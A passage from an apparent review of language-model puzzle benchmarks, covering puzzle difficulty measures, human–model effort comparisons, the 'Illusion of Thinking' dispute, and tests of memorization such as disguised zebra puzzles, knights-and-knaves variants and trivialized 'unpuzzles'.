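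Whether written sets cover more genres than generated ones depends on how their builders collected the puzzles. Puzzling-Bench is broad because its source website accepts almost any kind of puzzle. The Connections benchmarks contain only one game, and BrainTeaser (2023) has two types of lateral-thinking puzzle. Among generated sets, ZebraLogic has one genre, but *SAT-RL* (2026) counts 36 puzzle families in Enigmata, and Xiong and colleagues count 35 tasks in SynLogic. Both collections cover more genres than many written sets, though they probably lack open-ended riddles because programs check the answers.

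Written sets have a clearer advantage in the variety of knowledge they require, partly because some researchers, such as Lin and colleagues, deliberately generated puzzles that require none. A program that generates puzzles from a database of facts could narrow this gap.

The claim has the least support on logical structure. To test it, researchers would have to formalize the puzzles in a written set, as Xiong and colleagues did for their 86 seeds, and compare their structures with those in a generated set. They would also have to decide which differences matter. SATBench's random formulas could easily include more distinct structures than any written set, but a solver can approach all of them the same way, by looking for choices that satisfy every condition.

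## What makes a puzzle hard, and is it the same for people and models?

Within a given type, the puzzles that are harder for people are generally harder for models too, but which types are harder can differ completely between the two. In a 2026 comparison of five types, arithmetic puzzles took people the longest, yet every model needed the least reasoning to solve them. Making a puzzle longer reliably makes it harder for models, although limits on how much they can write explain part of the effect. Changes that don't affect the logic, such as turning each condition into a short story, can also lower scores sharply.

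### Five measures of difficulty

| Measure | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generator settings | Grid size in ZebraLogic | Puzzles with the same settings can differ greatly |
| Solver effort | Contradictions that Z3 runs into | Depends on how the solver searches |
| Users' ratings | Votes on Braingle | Depends on who votes and what they enjoy |
| Human solving rates | Results of a school contest | Depends on who enters |
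| Model solving rates | Accuracy on a benchmark | Goes out of date with each new model |

Difficulty ratings are of little use for comparing puzzles once a benchmark's builder has used them to choose the puzzles. The Braingle set contains only the site's hardest puzzles, and their ratings (2.30 to 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4) span too narrow a range to predict which ones a model will miss. Ratings also may not reflect what makes a puzzle hard for models, which did worse on logic puzzles with many possible arrangements than on others that users rated about equally hard.

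Generators have a different problem. Their random choices produce too few hard puzzles. Xiong and colleagues score each puzzle in PuzzleClone on the number of unknowns, the number of conditions, the length of the text and the range of values. Only 32% of the finished puzzles score above 0.5, their threshold for "hard". The more conditions a program adds at random, the more likely they are to contradict one another and leave no solution. ZebraLogic's generator avoids this by filling in a grid first and then using only clues that are true of it.

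The PuzzleClone difficulty score only modestly separates hard puzzles from normal ones. All 23 models that Xiong and colleagues tested did worse on the hard puzzles, by between 3.5 points (Gemini 3 Pro) and 14.9 points (Claude Sonnet 4). Performance varied far more between models than between difficulty levels.

### Do people and models struggle with the same puzzles?

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave the same 100 puzzles to people and to three models. The set has 20 puzzles of each of five types, and every puzzle has between three and eight correct answers:

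- **Arithmetic:** make 24 from four given numbers.
- **Maze:** find a shortest path from start to goal.
- **Rooks:** place a given number of rooks on a small board with forbidden squares so that no two share a row or column.
- **Minesweeper:** pick a hidden cell that must be safe (or, in some puzzles, must be a mine).
- **Sudoku:** pick an empty cell where a given digit could legally go.

The human results come from 104 American adults, recruited online, who each attempted all 100 puzzles. They had two minutes and up to four tries per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered every puzzle 100 times from an image, at a low reasoning setting.

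People solved 90.5% of the puzzles and the models at least 98%, so there were too few failures to compare. Wang and colleagues instead measured effort, using the median time people took to reach a correct answer and the median number of reasoning tokens a model used to reach one. The table shows how closely the two measures rose and fell together across the 20 puzzles of each type, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

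| Type | People and GPT-5.6 Sol | People and Opus 4.8 | People and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Maze | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rooks | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Minesweeper | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Sudoku | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The means are about as high as those between models, which range from 0.60 to 0.72. The two very low figures are uncertain because each comes from only 20 puzzles. Each also seems to reflect the peculiarities of one model more than a general difference between people and models. GPT-5.6 Sol's effort on Sudoku also had little relation to the other models' effort (0.32 and 0.24), and the same is true of Gemini's effort on arithmetic (0.27 and 0.37).

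When Wang and colleagues pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlation between people and models turned negative, ranging from −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic was the slowest type for people but the least demanding for every model. Mazes took the most reasoning from models but less time than average for people. These differences between types outweighed the agreement within each type. A benchmark that mixes types can therefore rank its puzzles quite differently for people and models, even if both agree on which maze is hardest.

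Some of the disagreement may arise because time and tokens measure different kinds of effort. A person sees the walls of a maze at a glance, while a model may use many tokens locating them in the image. Typing a formula also takes a person longer than clicking a cell.

Even when people and models found the same puzzles hard, they chose different answers. Wang and colleagues measured variety on a scale from 0, where a solver always gives the same correct answer, to 1, where every correct answer is equally common. People averaged 0.82 and the models between 0.29 and 0.48. On Sudoku, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02. However, the human score comes from 104 people answering once each, while each model's score comes from asking that model 100 times, so part of the gap comes from differences between people.

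Mirroring a Sudoku or Minesweeper board changed which answers the models chose but had little effect on people. People were more influenced than the models by the puzzle they had just solved, but the models saw both puzzles in a single image, so the conditions were not quite the same.

### One puzzle in two formats

School contests provide a solving rate for each puzzle from people who were trying hard, which most puzzle sets lack. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (Majmudar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. In the "Rosetta Stone" format, a solver sees sentences in an unfamiliar language next to their translations, works out the grammar and translates new sentences. In the "Match-Up" format, the translations are in the wrong order and the solver has to match them to the sentences.

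The researchers converted the first format into the second by adding the answers to the list of examples and shuffling the English side, which left the language and its grammar unchanged. They tested 16 pairs of puzzles on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two high-school students with experience of such contests. Neither student saw both versions of the same puzzle. The table gives average percentage scores for the eight easier and eight harder pairs.

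| Solver | Easier, original | Easier, converted | Harder, original | Harder, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 91 | 99 | 94 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 77 | 70 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 76 | 81 | 65 |

Majmudar and colleagues conclude that the conversion left human performance stable. The students' average over all 16 pairs fell only from 92% to 87%, but they did better on the easier puzzles and clearly worse on the harder ones. With two people and eight scores in each column, neither change is strong evidence. GPT-5 fell much further overall, from 78% to 49%.

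The models' scores also became close to all-or-nothing. On 14 further pairs, Gemini got nine of the converted puzzles completely right and scored 15% or less on the other five, but it never scored below 56% on the originals. In the original format, a solver who has understood half the grammar can still translate some sentences. In a Match-Up, the solver first needs a starting clue, such as a name that looks alike in both languages ("Meeri" and "Mary" in a puzzle on Gilbertese), and a wrong first match can lead to more wrong matches. The marking also added some zeros, because answers in alphabetical order got no credit even if some of the matches were right.

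The contest results give a rough check on whether the same puzzles are hard for models and students. Across those 14 originals, each model's scores have a correlation of about 0.4 with the contestants' average scores, which could easily be chance with so few puzzles. GPT-5 scored 98% on one puzzle where contestants averaged 16%.

### Changing one feature at a time

A generator can change one feature of a puzzle and keep the rest the same, which is hard to do with puzzles that people wrote. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, generated puzzles about people who keep changing their clothes, location or music. Suppose Brent wears green socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music. These two statements then apply in order:

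1. Anyone in green socks now listens to electronic music.
2. Anyone in purple gloves whose last music was classical changes into yellow gloves.

Brent keeps his purple gloves, because the first statement has already changed his music. If the statements came in the opposite order, he would end up in yellow ones.

The generator has three settings. One is the number of statements, from 20 to 250. Another, called intrinsic difficulty, controls how many people and attributes the puzzle has and how complicated its statements can be. The third is the share of statements that affect the person in the final question.

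Length lowered the accuracy of the 22 reasoning models the most. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% with 20 statements to 76% with 250, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 99% to 68%. No other model solved more than half of the longest puzzles. Between the lowest and highest intrinsic difficulty, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 18 points and o3's by 16.

However, the researchers limited the puzzle and the model's output to 32,000 tokens in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached this limit on 268 of its 350 longest puzzles, so those results are weak evidence of how well it reasons. GPT-5 reached it on 32, more than a third of its failures at that length.

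Most models did worst when distractors, the statements that don't affect the person in the question, made up between half and three quarters of the puzzle, and better when there were more or fewer. With the length fixed, every added distractor replaces a relevant statement, although Kaiser and colleagues describe their three settings as independent. In a puzzle with 100 statements, 95 of them distractors, the person's state changes only five times. A solver can also ignore everyone else, because whether a statement applies to someone depends only on that person's own state.

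Bruun and Smart isolate the effect of distractors better in MultiZebraLogic, because they add red herrings to a logic grid puzzle without removing any real clues. Averaged over all grid sizes, one red herring lowered o3-mini's score by about 1 point and five lowered it by about 3. The loss came almost entirely from larger grids, including the 15-point drop on 4-by-5 grids. Irrelevant information seems to hurt a model mainly when it is already near its limit.

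The study found no clear pattern in which of its 14 types of clue were hard, and no type of red herring was especially confusing. With only 100 puzzles per grid size, it could have missed moderate differences. The setting made no significant difference either. Of the 4-by-5 puzzles, o3-mini solved 40% of the English ones about houses, 33% of the Danish ones about houses, and 42% of the Danish ones about open sandwiches.

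### Same length, different structure

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses problems in which every condition has the form "A or B". A simple program can solve even very large problems of this kind quickly. The conditions can still form long chains, because "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true.

Some of the problems have no solution because their chains form a contradiction. Suppose that if Ann comes to a party, so does Ben, and if Ben comes, Ann stays away. If Ann stays away, Cal comes, and if Cal comes, so does Ann. Then Ann can neither come nor stay away. Researchers can have the generator make such a loop any length.

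The table gives the percentage of problems that each of two models solved when the problems had about 50 conditions. For the first structure, a model had to recognize that no solution exists, and for the other three it had to find one.

| Structure | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| A contradictory loop | 56.7 | 81.7 |
| Variables that must be equal or opposite to others | 8.3 | 8.3 |
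| Some forced values, plus simple conditions | 98.3 | 76.7 |
| Two groups of simple conditions joined by one link | 83.3 | 61.7 |

At the same length, gpt-oss-120b's score ranges from 8% to 98%. Each figure comes from only ten problems in six wordings, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. The number of conditions alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

Results also depended on whether the researchers asked for a solution or only whether one existed. On the problems about equal and opposite variables, gpt-oss-120b always correctly said that a solution existed but rarely found one. Llama 3.3 70B said that 88% of the unsolvable problems had a solution. A benchmark that asks only for a yes or no could make both models look much better than they are.

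Changing a puzzle's wording but not its logic sometimes lowered scores sharply. Scores were similar across six sets of sentence templates, such as one about team membership and one about locked doors. But they fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each condition as a short narrative paragraph, and detective stories were the hardest. An automatic check accepted 95% of the rewritten conditions on the first attempt, so mistranslation probably explains little of the drop. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the extra text and the less visible structure.

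The order of the conditions also affected scores, though it would not affect a program that reads them all before it starts. Shuffling them helped with the equal and opposite variables, perhaps because it broke up groups of conditions that had led models to commit to a wrong idea early.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple drew a much broader conclusion from this kind of experiment. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles pass a certain complexity. They used four puzzles that a program can make larger and check move by move:

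| Puzzle | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | At least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | At least (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | The boat holds two people for up to three pairs, and three people for more |
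| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible | Grows with the number of blocks |

To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023, but the same rule solves both.

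Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens, but long reasoning helped on medium ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help.

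A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared the same month. According to its acknowledgments, Claude Opus wrote most of it. The reply makes three main objections, which aren't equally strong.

The first objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, is correct and serious. It has long been known that a boat for three can take at most five pairs across under these rules, so every River Crossing puzzle with six or more pairs had no solution. Failing one of these doesn't show any weakness in a model's reasoning. But the mistake doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

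The second objection is that models ran out of room to write their answers. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for ten disks needs about 10,000 tokens, which fits within the limit. The solution for 13 disks has 8,191 moves and wouldn't fit. The limit could therefore explain failures on the tallest towers, but is unlikely to explain those on towers of ten disks or fewer. The reply also suggests that models have some awareness of their limits. This might explain why they wrote less on larger puzzles, since a model that expects not to finish could give up early.

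The third objection is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. This seems right, and it helps explain the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. It would solve about 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Accuracy would collapse even though the model applied the rule equally well at every size. Real mistakes aren't independent, and a model can sometimes correct them, but a sudden drop doesn't by itself show that reasoning has broken down.

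A narrower finding still holds for models from early 2025. They couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in text, even when given the procedure, and long reasoning was wasted on the easiest puzzles. That matters to anyone who wants a model to do long, exact work without tools. The claim of a fundamental limit is much weaker. Lin and colleagues claimed a similar limit based on ZebraLogic, and models overcame it within about a year, at least on that benchmark's own puzzles.

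Other tests of exact work suggest that the point of collapse has moved, and scores for the latest models on the same four puzzles would show how far. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the Apple paper, could follow 250 of CogniLoad's statements in order and answer correctly three times out of four. A model that can run code could avoid the problem by writing a few lines that print the moves for any number of disks, but this would test programming instead of step-by-step execution.

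### Puzzles chosen because people find them easy

Some benchmark builders look for questions that people find easy and models get wrong. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday physical and social situations, including trick questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. The team used to claim on its website that these people outscored every model, including the best, Claude Fable, at 81.9%, but has since crossed out that claim. With only nine people tested, a lead of about 2 points was too small to be reliable.

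*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for a different weakness, failing an easy question some of the time. The Google researchers wrote short questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and made three variants of each with changes such as new names or a different layout. The final set has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

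Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Solver | One try (%) | All 16 right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
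| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| People (original questions only) | 90.8 | – |

The first five models average 85.8% on the stricter measure. They also beat people on a single try, even though the selection favored people. The researchers kept a question only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one model from an earlier group failed it. People averaged 80.3% before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard or that had other faults.

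No one measured how often people would get all 16 right. If each try had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would do this only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster on certain questions, so the true figure would be higher, but there is no reason to assume it would be near 100%. The models' mistakes cluster too. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were independent, it would have scored about 70% instead of 92.4%, so it must fail repeatedly on a few questions and almost never on the rest.

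Visual perception, rather than logic, accounts for 73% of the remaining mistakes, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the nine best models got all 16 answers right for 83% to 97% of the text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% of those with images. Only two of the 136 families test logical deduction, while 12 require counting objects in a picture.

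## Have models solved the puzzles or remembered them?

Models have done both. GPT-4o filled in one famous grid puzzle almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing after Beyer and Reed replaced the puzzle's nouns. The strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all program-generated grid puzzles, so they no longer need to remember answers, though they may rely on methods practiced on thousands of similar puzzles. A more persistent failure is treating a changed version of a familiar puzzle as the original.

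### Three kinds of memory

Memory can raise a model's score in two ways. The model can recall an answer, such as the fact that the Japanese man owns the zebra, which works only if it has seen that puzzle. It can also recall a method, such as starting with the character that has the fewest options left, which works on any puzzle of the same type. Memory lowers scores on altered puzzles when the model recognizes the original, misses the change, and gives the old answer.

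A freshly generated puzzle rules out the first kind if the generator can make enough different puzzles. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, estimate that their generator could make about 10<sup>24</sup> different puzzles with eight characters. There are so few two-character puzzles that they used 200 for training instead of the usual 1,000. Once a fixed set of generated puzzles such as ZebraLogic is public, later models may train on it.

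A model may solve a fresh puzzle by recalling a method, because developers use the same kinds of generator for training. The generators in *Enigmata* can make unlimited puzzles for this purpose. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) trains on 30,000 generated zebra puzzles and tests on 500 others. A model that does well on the 500 has learned something that works on new zebra puzzles, but it may be no better at working out how to solve an unfamiliar type.

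### Two famous puzzles in disguise

Beyer and Reed's benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, tests whether models rely on the words of puzzles they have probably seen. Its first part uses the 1962 zebra puzzle and a popular variant, called the Einstein puzzle, with a fish in place of the zebra. Both have five houses and five categories. Each has 19 variants with the same logic:

- One variant keeps all the original nouns but puts the clues into uniform sentences, such as "the spanish is the owner of the dog".
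- Fifteen variants replace between one and five whole categories, for example drinks with hobbies. There are three for each number of categories.
- Three variants keep the categories but replace every value, for example yellow with azure.

The GPT models were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores fell as more categories were changed, ending close to the 20% of cells that random guessing gets right. Replacing only the values had about the same effect as replacing all five categories. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two categories changed. On the zebra puzzle, no model except R1 clearly beat guessing with more than two changes, and R1's results were erratic.

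Recall alone would produce a gradual fall. Changing the drinks to hobbies doesn't affect where the nationalities or pets belong, so a model that remembers the old answer can still fill in those rows. If it guessed the disguised rows, it would average 84% with one category changed, 68% with two, 52% with three, 36% with four and 20% with five. R1's mistakes fit this pattern. In the wrong answers that Beyer and Reed examined, all its mistakes were in the disguised rows. A solver working from the clues would be unlikely to make mistakes only in those rows, because most clues link one category to another.

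### Does the disguise make the puzzles harder?

If the disguise made a puzzle harder, some of the drop in scores would have nothing to do with memory. Beyer and Reed found that open models scored about the same on the disguised classics as on newly generated puzzles of the same size, which suggests the disguise adds little difficulty. But these models got only 14% to 34% of cells right on new 5-by-5 puzzles, so their scores had little room to fall. The GPT models, whose scores fell furthest, were not tested on new puzzles.

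One clue in the Einstein puzzle may well be harder when the puzzle is disguised. It places the green house "on the left of" the white one, and the intended answer requires the two to be next to each other. If the green house can be anywhere to the left, other grids also fit all the clues, including one with the green house first and the white house last. A model that remembers the original answer doesn't have to choose between the two readings. Beyer and Reed report that the GPT models misinterpreted position clues in 28% of the wrong answers examined, often by reading "to the left" as "somewhere to the left".

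The disguise isn't the only evidence for memory. GPT-4o solved almost none of ZebraLogic's extra-large puzzles, the group that includes 5-by-5 grids, yet it was nearly perfect on a famous puzzle of that size. It is hard to see how it could do that without having seen the puzzle before.

### 42 sizes and 12 levels

The second part of Mystery-Zebra has 4,250 new puzzles in 42 sizes, from one category with two values to seven categories with seven values each. The puzzles have 12 difficulty levels, based on how much information the clues give. A level 1 clue may be that the dog's owner drinks coffee. A level 5 clue may be only that one person lives somewhere to the left of another, and a level 12 clue only that a person lacks at least one of two attributes. Every puzzle has at least one clue from its own level and can also include easier ones.

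The best of the six open models, Llama 3.3 70B, got 57% of cells right at level 1 and 31% at level 12. Part of this drop comes from grid size, because the top three levels leave out the smallest grids. Beyer and Reed found that accuracy correlated most strongly with the number of values per category (−0.70, compared with −0.17 for level).

The first correlation comes partly from the scoring. Guessing gets half the cells right when each category has two values but only a seventh when it has seven, so even a model that ignored the clues would do worse on larger grids. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored near the guessing rate on most sizes, has one of the strongest correlations (−0.83).

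These models are now old. The three models in *HyperLogic*'s 2026 comparison solved nearly all of a ZebraLogic sample, so they could probably solve a disguised version of a classic 5-by-5 puzzle without remembering the original.

### Knights and knaves

Mystery-Zebra tests finished models whose training data is unknown. Xie and colleagues instead trained models on knights-and-knaves puzzles they had made themselves, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. *Exploring the Limitations of LLMs Logical Reasoning Capabilities* (Scholz, 2025) gives an example in which one person says that the other is a knave, and the other says that they are both of the same type.

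If the first person is a knave, their statement is false, so the second person is a knight. But the second person says that the two are of the same type, which would be false, and a knight cannot lie. The first person must therefore be a knight and the second a knave. This is consistent, because the second person's statement is then false.

In general, if B<sub>i</sub> means that person i is a knight and S<sub>i</sub> is that person's statement, a solution must make B<sub>i</sub> true exactly when S<sub>i</sub> is true, for every person. Xie and colleagues' generator works as follows:

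1. It makes up a statement for each of two to eight people, joining claims about who is a knight with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if".
2. A solver finds the answer, and another program writes out the reasoning.
3. Templates turn the puzzle into English with random names.

The program can then make a small change to the puzzle. Two kinds of change affect the logic by replacing one person's statement or a single claim within it, and these always change the answer. Four other kinds affect the wording by using unusual names, relabeling the two roles, reordering the statements, or swapping the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

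### A score for memorization

Xie and colleagues measure memorization by how often a model solves a puzzle but fails after a small change:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. The score is accuracy multiplied by one minus consistency, so a model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those scores 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. A low score can mean either that the model reasons well or that it solves hardly anything, so accuracy has to be reported too.

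A high score doesn't prove memorization either. A model that remembered nothing but had an independent 70% chance of solving each version of a puzzle would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on unseen ones gives better evidence, since careless mistakes should affect both. Scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, and reached about 0.5 on those with eight people.

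The models also got better at new puzzles while they memorized old ones. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes too, which memorized answers can't explain. As training went on, Llama 3 8B failed the changed versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles it had solved. Its memorization score still rose because it was solving many more of the training puzzles.

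The trained models had the most trouble when the roles were swapped so that knights lied, and they solved almost none of those puzzles. Xie and colleagues suggest that this may have less to do with remembered puzzles than with the usual association between knights and honor.

The study's puzzles are no longer hard for the best models. In 2024, most models solved no more than 11% of the eight-person puzzles, but o1 solved 86%. In 2025, Scholz generated new puzzles with varied names, places and role labels, and found that the accuracy of o1-mini and o4-mini fell only slightly as the number of people increased. The models that *HyperLogic* compared also solved nearly every puzzle in TruthQuest, a similar set.

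### Famous puzzles made trivial

A disguised puzzle may be harder than the original, so a lower score on it is difficult to interpret. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, avoided this problem by making puzzles easier. They created "unpuzzles" by changing a few words or numbers in each of 97 puzzles that are common on the web, so that the answer became obvious.

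One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both change to the third color. Can all the chameleons end up the same color? They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to be one color, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must be 0. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of them can reach 0 in steps of 3.

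The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can simply pair off and all turn maroon. o1 answered yes, but it reached that answer by adapting the argument about differences and never mentioned the pairing.

Malek and colleagues also had models rewrite 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings, then checked the new versions and edited some. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who change teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

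| Model | Originals (97) | Unpuzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (64) | Unpuzzles in a new setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |

All ten models in the full test scored lower on the unpuzzles than on the original puzzles, by 13 to 62 points according to the paper's table (its text gives a range of 9 to 54). Added difficulty can't explain the drop, because the unpuzzles are easier.

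It is less clear how much of the failure comes from memory. The new settings removed only about a fifth of the mistakes for most models in the table, and for o3 the improvement was about three questions. But human readers found material from the original puzzle in most of the wrong answers, including about 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. Models may still recognize the original puzzle in a new setting, in which case the comparison would underestimate the effect of memory.

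The newest models in this test are from the first half of 2025, but Fascendini and colleagues found a similar failure in 2026 with their trick-free riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided it.

### Familiar games with unusual rules

Changing the rules of a familiar game also tests whether a model reads the question. *HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,250 puzzles from ten games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and zebra puzzles. Some are larger than usual or have less helpful clues. Others have an unusual form, such as Sudoku with letters or irregular regions, or add a rule, such as no repeats on the diagonals.

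All 21 models did worse on the new puzzles than on ordinary ones. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign of "heavy reliance on memorized stereotypes", but their own analysis suggests that the drop came mainly from added difficulty. They estimated how much each kind of change lowered the accuracy of open models. A larger search space lowered it by 74 points on Binario, a puzzle played with two symbols, and by 39 points on Sudoku. The extra Sudoku rules lowered it by 14 points. The only change to the solvable zebra puzzles was to make the clues less restrictive, which lowered accuracy by 34 points but also made the puzzles harder for an automatic solver. The researchers limited reasoning to about 32,000 tokens, so some attempts at the larger puzzles may have failed only because they reached this limit.

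The best evidence for trouble with unfamiliar rules comes from Minesweeper. In one variant, the numbers count clusters of neighboring mines instead of single mines. An automatic solver needed fewer decisions on these puzzles than on ordinary boards because they included more clues, but changes to Minesweeper's rules lowered the models' scores by about 30 points. This doesn't prove that the models were following the old rule, because a solver has to keep track of which mines touch, and the count of decisions doesn't include that work.

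Liang and colleagues also had models sort 50 wrong answers from each of four models by cause. For gpt-oss-120b, the best open model, 18% of the mistakes were misunderstood rules or misapplied methods, and 38% were false statements during the reasoning. The study includes no models from 2026, so its results are a poor guide to current ones.

### Puzzles with no solution

Zebra puzzles normally have exactly one solution, and a model may learn to expect one. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems. One test has 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable zebra puzzles. For the unsolvable mazes, a program blocked a spot that every route passed through, and a search confirmed that no route was left.

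By late 2025, leading models usually noticed when a zebra puzzle had no solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 92.7% across the solvable and unsolvable halves of the zebra test, so it must have recognized at least 85% of the unsolvable puzzles, even if it solved all the solvable ones. GPT-5.1, at a low reasoning setting, recognized 94.5% of the unsolvable problems across the zebra test and a sliding-tile puzzle.

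They did much worse on competition mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95.0% of the real problems but recognized only 21.2% of the impossible ones. A language model designed the contradictions in the impossible problems, and these may be subtler than a blocked maze. The results therefore don't show whether the subject or the kind of contradiction caused the difference.

Training a model only on solvable problems can teach it to always give an answer. Such training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on solvable problems from 15.9% to 39.6%, but lowered the share of impossible problems it recognized from 34.6% to 4.1%. When the training also included impossible problems, penalized wrongly calling a problem impossible, and ran longer, accuracy on solvable problems reached 51.3% and the model recognized 58.9% of impossible ones.

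A model can also answer "unsolvable" just because it failed to find a solution. Liang and colleagues included unsolvable versions of all ten games and checked the reasons four models gave for their correct verdicts. The stronger models usually gave a valid reason, while MiniMax-M1 often gave none. Peng and colleagues tested solvable puzzles alongside impossible ones, which at least reveals when a model calls every puzzle unsolvable.

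### Which remedies work?

| Remedy | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise a famous puzzle | Whether success depends on the original words | Whether a lower score comes from lost memory or harder wording |
| Generate fresh puzzles | That the model doesn't need a remembered answer | Whether training taught it a method for that type of puzzle |
| Change the rules | Whether a model can adapt a familiar method | Whether a failure comes from habit or added difficulty |
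| Make a famous puzzle trivial | Whether a model overlooks a change that makes the task easier | Whether it could have solved the original without remembering it |
| Remove the solution | Whether a model assumes that every puzzle has an answer | Whether it has seen a particular puzzle before |
| Use puzzles posted after the training cutoff | How a model does on puzzles it can't have seen | Whether older puzzles were easier or better remembered |

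Fresh puzzles are the best protection against remembered answers, but they are easy to make only when a program can generate them. For riddles and other written puzzles, researchers rely mainly on rewriting old puzzles and checking posting dates, and neither method keeps difficulty constant. The rewritten puzzles in BrainTeaser (2023) were sometimes easier than the originals, and the newest puzzles in Puzzling-Bench may be harder than the old ones. Posting dates also stop helping once a newer model has trained on the same puzzles.

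Small changes to a familiar puzzle are more informative when researchers also make them to an unfamiliar one. Humanity's First Exam, for example, measures whether models stay correct across variants of new questions, so a mistake need not come from remembering the original. Beyer and Reed could add a similar control to Mystery-Zebra by changing the nouns in one of their newly generated puzzles. If scores also fell on that puzzle, the new wording would be part of the problem, because the model would have no old answer to remember.

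## Does a puzzle score measure logical reasoning in general?

A puzzle score measures part of what people call logical reasoning. Which part it measures depends on the model's training and whether the model can use tools. Models that rank high on ZebraLogic also tend to rank high in math and coding, but general model strength could explain that. When researchers added generated puzzles to a model's training, its scores rose by 6 to 10 points on other puzzle benchmarks but by about 1 to 2 points in math, coding and science. Reasoning models tend to apply textbook logic to everyday statements that most people would probably read differently.

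### What makes a test valid?

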